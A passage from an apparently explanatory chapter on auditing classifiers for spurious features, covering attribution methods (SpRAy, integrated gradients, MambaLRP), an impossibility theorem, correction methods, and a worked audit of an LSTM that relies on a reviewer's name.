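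Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had much more trouble with SpRAy. They used it to group images by a known spurious feature in nine versions of five datasets. They had built eight of these versions so that very few images broke the correlation. Only five versions gave usable groups. The groups were almost perfect when the feature was background brightness in simple artificial images. In photographs of faces with a watermark whose transparency varied, only 20% of one small group had the right label. SpRAy also needed a lot of tuning and manual inspection.

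Some of SpRAy's failures are encouraging for discovery, though. It grouped microscope images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and photographs of faces by background colour. These features did not help sort the images by the known feature, but an auditor would want to find such accidental correlations.

Heatmaps of text are harder to group because the same word can appear anywhere in a text. An auditor can instead average each word's scores over thousands of texts and read the highest-scoring words. A reviewer's name that scores high in hundreds of reviews should stand out, but a combination of ordinary words may not.

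### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what we can infer about a model's behaviour from its attribution scores alone. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores $\Phi_j$ of all features always satisfy

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X),$$

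where $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution of inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input, for example that the output responds to a feature or that it doesn't. A decision rule has a success rate for each hypothesis, and the theorem considers the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. Guessing the second hypothesis with probability $p$, without using the scores, gives success rates of $1-p$ and $p$, which add up to 1. No rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee better than this guessing.

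An attribution score that satisfies completeness depends on the model's output at the baseline, which can be far from the actual input, so it can be misleading about how the model behaves near that input. Suppose a model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness then requires the input's score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. One model computes $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. Both scores are 1, but a small increase in the input from its actual value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A third model rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Its score is 0, the same as for a model that ignores the input.

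The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within some interval around its actual value, and that the baseline gives weight to values outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions like those in the example, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. The result fails for linear models, where integrated gradients and SHAP can be informative.

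Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general, though it may still usually be right, because the worst case may be rare among trained models. But the researchers also report failures on average, for a family of polynomial models and in experiments with eight tabular and image datasets.

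In an audit of text, the theorem rules out using a low score alone to clear a suspected feature when the score comes from a method the theorem covers, such as integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may still be useful for choosing which words to test. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, because occlusion scores don't add up to a fixed total.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. As with random replacements, if the answer never changes, the auditor can put an upper bound on how often it would. For example, if swapping the suspected word never changes the answer in 59 randomly chosen texts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the swap would change it in fewer than about 5% of such texts.

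### Bias and distant context in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to look for gender bias in Mamba models that predict a person's occupation from a short medical biography. They counted how many of the five most relevant words in each biography were gendered. For nurses, the share was 5.8% in the model with 130 million parameters and 4.2% in the one with 1.4 billion. For surgeons, it was 0.9% and 0.1%. In the smaller model, all the gendered words for nurses were female.

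These shares are lower than those an earlier study found for three transformers, including GPT-2, which had 24% for nurses and 14% for surgeons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the Mamba models depend less on gendered words and that bias decreases with size. But two Mamba models are too few to establish an effect of size, and a word can affect the prediction without being among the top five. Replacing "she" with "he" in the same biographies would show more directly how often gender changes the predicted occupation.

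They also examined whether Mamba uses distant context. They asked the 130-million-parameter model to summarize 127 long texts of up to 8,192 tokens, generated ten tokens for each, and traced which input tokens were relevant to them. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few before the generated word, but others were spread over the whole text. In one example, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and earlier dates in the text received high relevance. This suggests that the model can use distant information. Changing those dates would test whether the answer changes with them.

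In a Mamba model for images, MambaLRP also highlighted a Chinese watermark that other methods missed or showed only in part. The next step would be to remove the watermark, as with the source tag on the horse photographs.

### Penalising the score during training

Once an audit has confirmed a spurious feature, attribution can also help to remove it. Rieger and co-workers (2020), who include the first author of the paper on contextual decomposition, add a penalty on the β score of an unwanted input to the training objective. For an LSTM classifier, such an objective can take the form

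$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \big\| W \beta_T^{S}(x) \big\|_1 ,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, $S$ is the unwanted input, such as the reviewer's name, and $W\beta_T^{S}$ is its contribution to the scores for the answers. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training may sacrifice to make this contribution small. Because β is computed with differentiable functions, ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

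Training can make β small while the network still depends on the name. Suppose the network stores the name in one entry of its state and uses that entry to set an input gate at the full stop. The full stop supplies content of 1 to a second entry, which receives 0.9 if the gate was set by "Maria" and 0.1 if it was set by "Daniel". Both sorting rules for contextual decomposition assign the product of the name's gate and the full stop's content to γ. If the output reads only the second entry, the penalty is therefore zero, even though swapping the name changes that entry by 0.8. Hao's hand-built automaton already stores information in this way.

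An auditor therefore can't use a low β as evidence that such training has worked. The auditor can test the dependence directly by swapping names or by measuring accuracy on data where the name no longer predicts the label.

Delzer and Bender used the second approach to compare five correction methods, which did not include the β penalty. All their results are for image classifiers. Eight of the nine dataset versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in each group that broke the correlation. One classifier of tissue samples had 99% accuracy on validation data, where colour still predicted the class, and 55.3% on a balanced test set.

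The method closest to the β penalty is RR-ClArC. It finds a direction $v$ in the network's activations $a$ that represents the spurious feature, and penalises the output's sensitivity to it. Leaving out the weights for different classes, its objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

A model can also satisfy this penalty without removing the dependence, because saturation can make the derivative small. The table shows how much the methods helped when given the correct labels for the spurious feature. The groups are the combinations of class and feature, and the figures are averages over the nine dataset versions.

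| Method | How it corrects the model | Average accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | retrains the last layer on balanced data | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | removes the feature's direction from the activations | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
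| CFKD | adds altered images with corrected labels | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Penalising sensitivity therefore often reduces real dependence despite the loophole, but not always. On one version of the tissue data, RR-ClArC slightly reduced average accuracy, from 75.4% to 75.1%, and with labels from SpRAy it reduced accuracy on images of ovarian follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions. It doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, but it needs a teacher to judge the altered images. In these experiments the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD used knowledge that would be hard to obtain in practice. With text, a similar correction can take much less work. Adding copies of each review with the name swapped and the label unchanged directly trains the network to ignore the name.

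### Auditing a sentiment model for a reviewer's name

Suppose an LSTM classifies reviews as positive or negative, and each review begins with the reviewer's name. In the training data, 90% of Maria's reviews are positive and 90% of Daniel's are negative. The model is 95% accurate on test reviews with the same pattern. The specification says that only the text of the review should count, so the name is a suspected spurious feature. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

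To choose an attribution method, the auditor trains a copy of the LSTM on data where an invented name always goes with a positive label. LIME ranks this name first more reliably than the other methods do, so she uses it on the original model. There, it places "Maria" among the top three words in 120 of 200 reviews. This supports the suspicion that the model relies on the name but doesn't confirm it.

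She then takes 400 new reviews, half positive, and runs each with "Maria" and with "Daniel". The answer changes in 72 of them, or 18%. As a control, she swaps two names whose reviews were equally often positive and negative in training, and the answer changes in only 4 reviews. So the model responds to what the names predicted in training, not just to any change of name. Most of the 72 reviews contain both praise and criticism, so a small effect from the name can change the answer.

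Next she checks whether the LSTM carries the name forward in its state. Copying the whole state just after the name is guaranteed to transfer the name's effect, so she tests the state ten words later. On half of the reviews, she averages the difference between the states ten words after "Maria" and ten words after "Daniel", keeping those ten words the same. On the other half, she swaps only the two runs' components along this average difference, in both the hidden state and the cell state, then runs the network on the rest of the review.

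The full swap changes the positive score minus the negative score by 1.4 on average. Swapping only the one component changes it by 1.1, while swapping the component along a random direction has almost no effect. The state therefore still holds the name's influence after ten words, mostly in one direction, and the network uses it later. The remaining 0.3 may lie in other directions or depend on the particular review.

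Finally, to measure how much this hurts the model's performance, she collects another set of reviews and assigns the names at random, so that the name no longer predicts the label.

| Name | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 97% correct | 78% correct |
| Daniel | 80% correct | 96% correct |

Average accuracy over the four groups is 88%, seven points below the original test result. The losses are in negative reviews by Maria and positive reviews by Daniel, as we'd expect if the model uses the name.

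She concludes that the LSTM uses the names "Maria" and "Daniel" when they appear at the start of a review, that it carries this information in its state for at least ten words, and that its accuracy falls to 78% in the worst group when the correlation no longer holds. She hasn't tested other names, names later in the text, or writing habits that might identify a reviewer without the name. If the developers retrain the model on reviews with swapped names, she should repeat the test with names that weren't swapped, because the new model may have learned to ignore only the swapped names.
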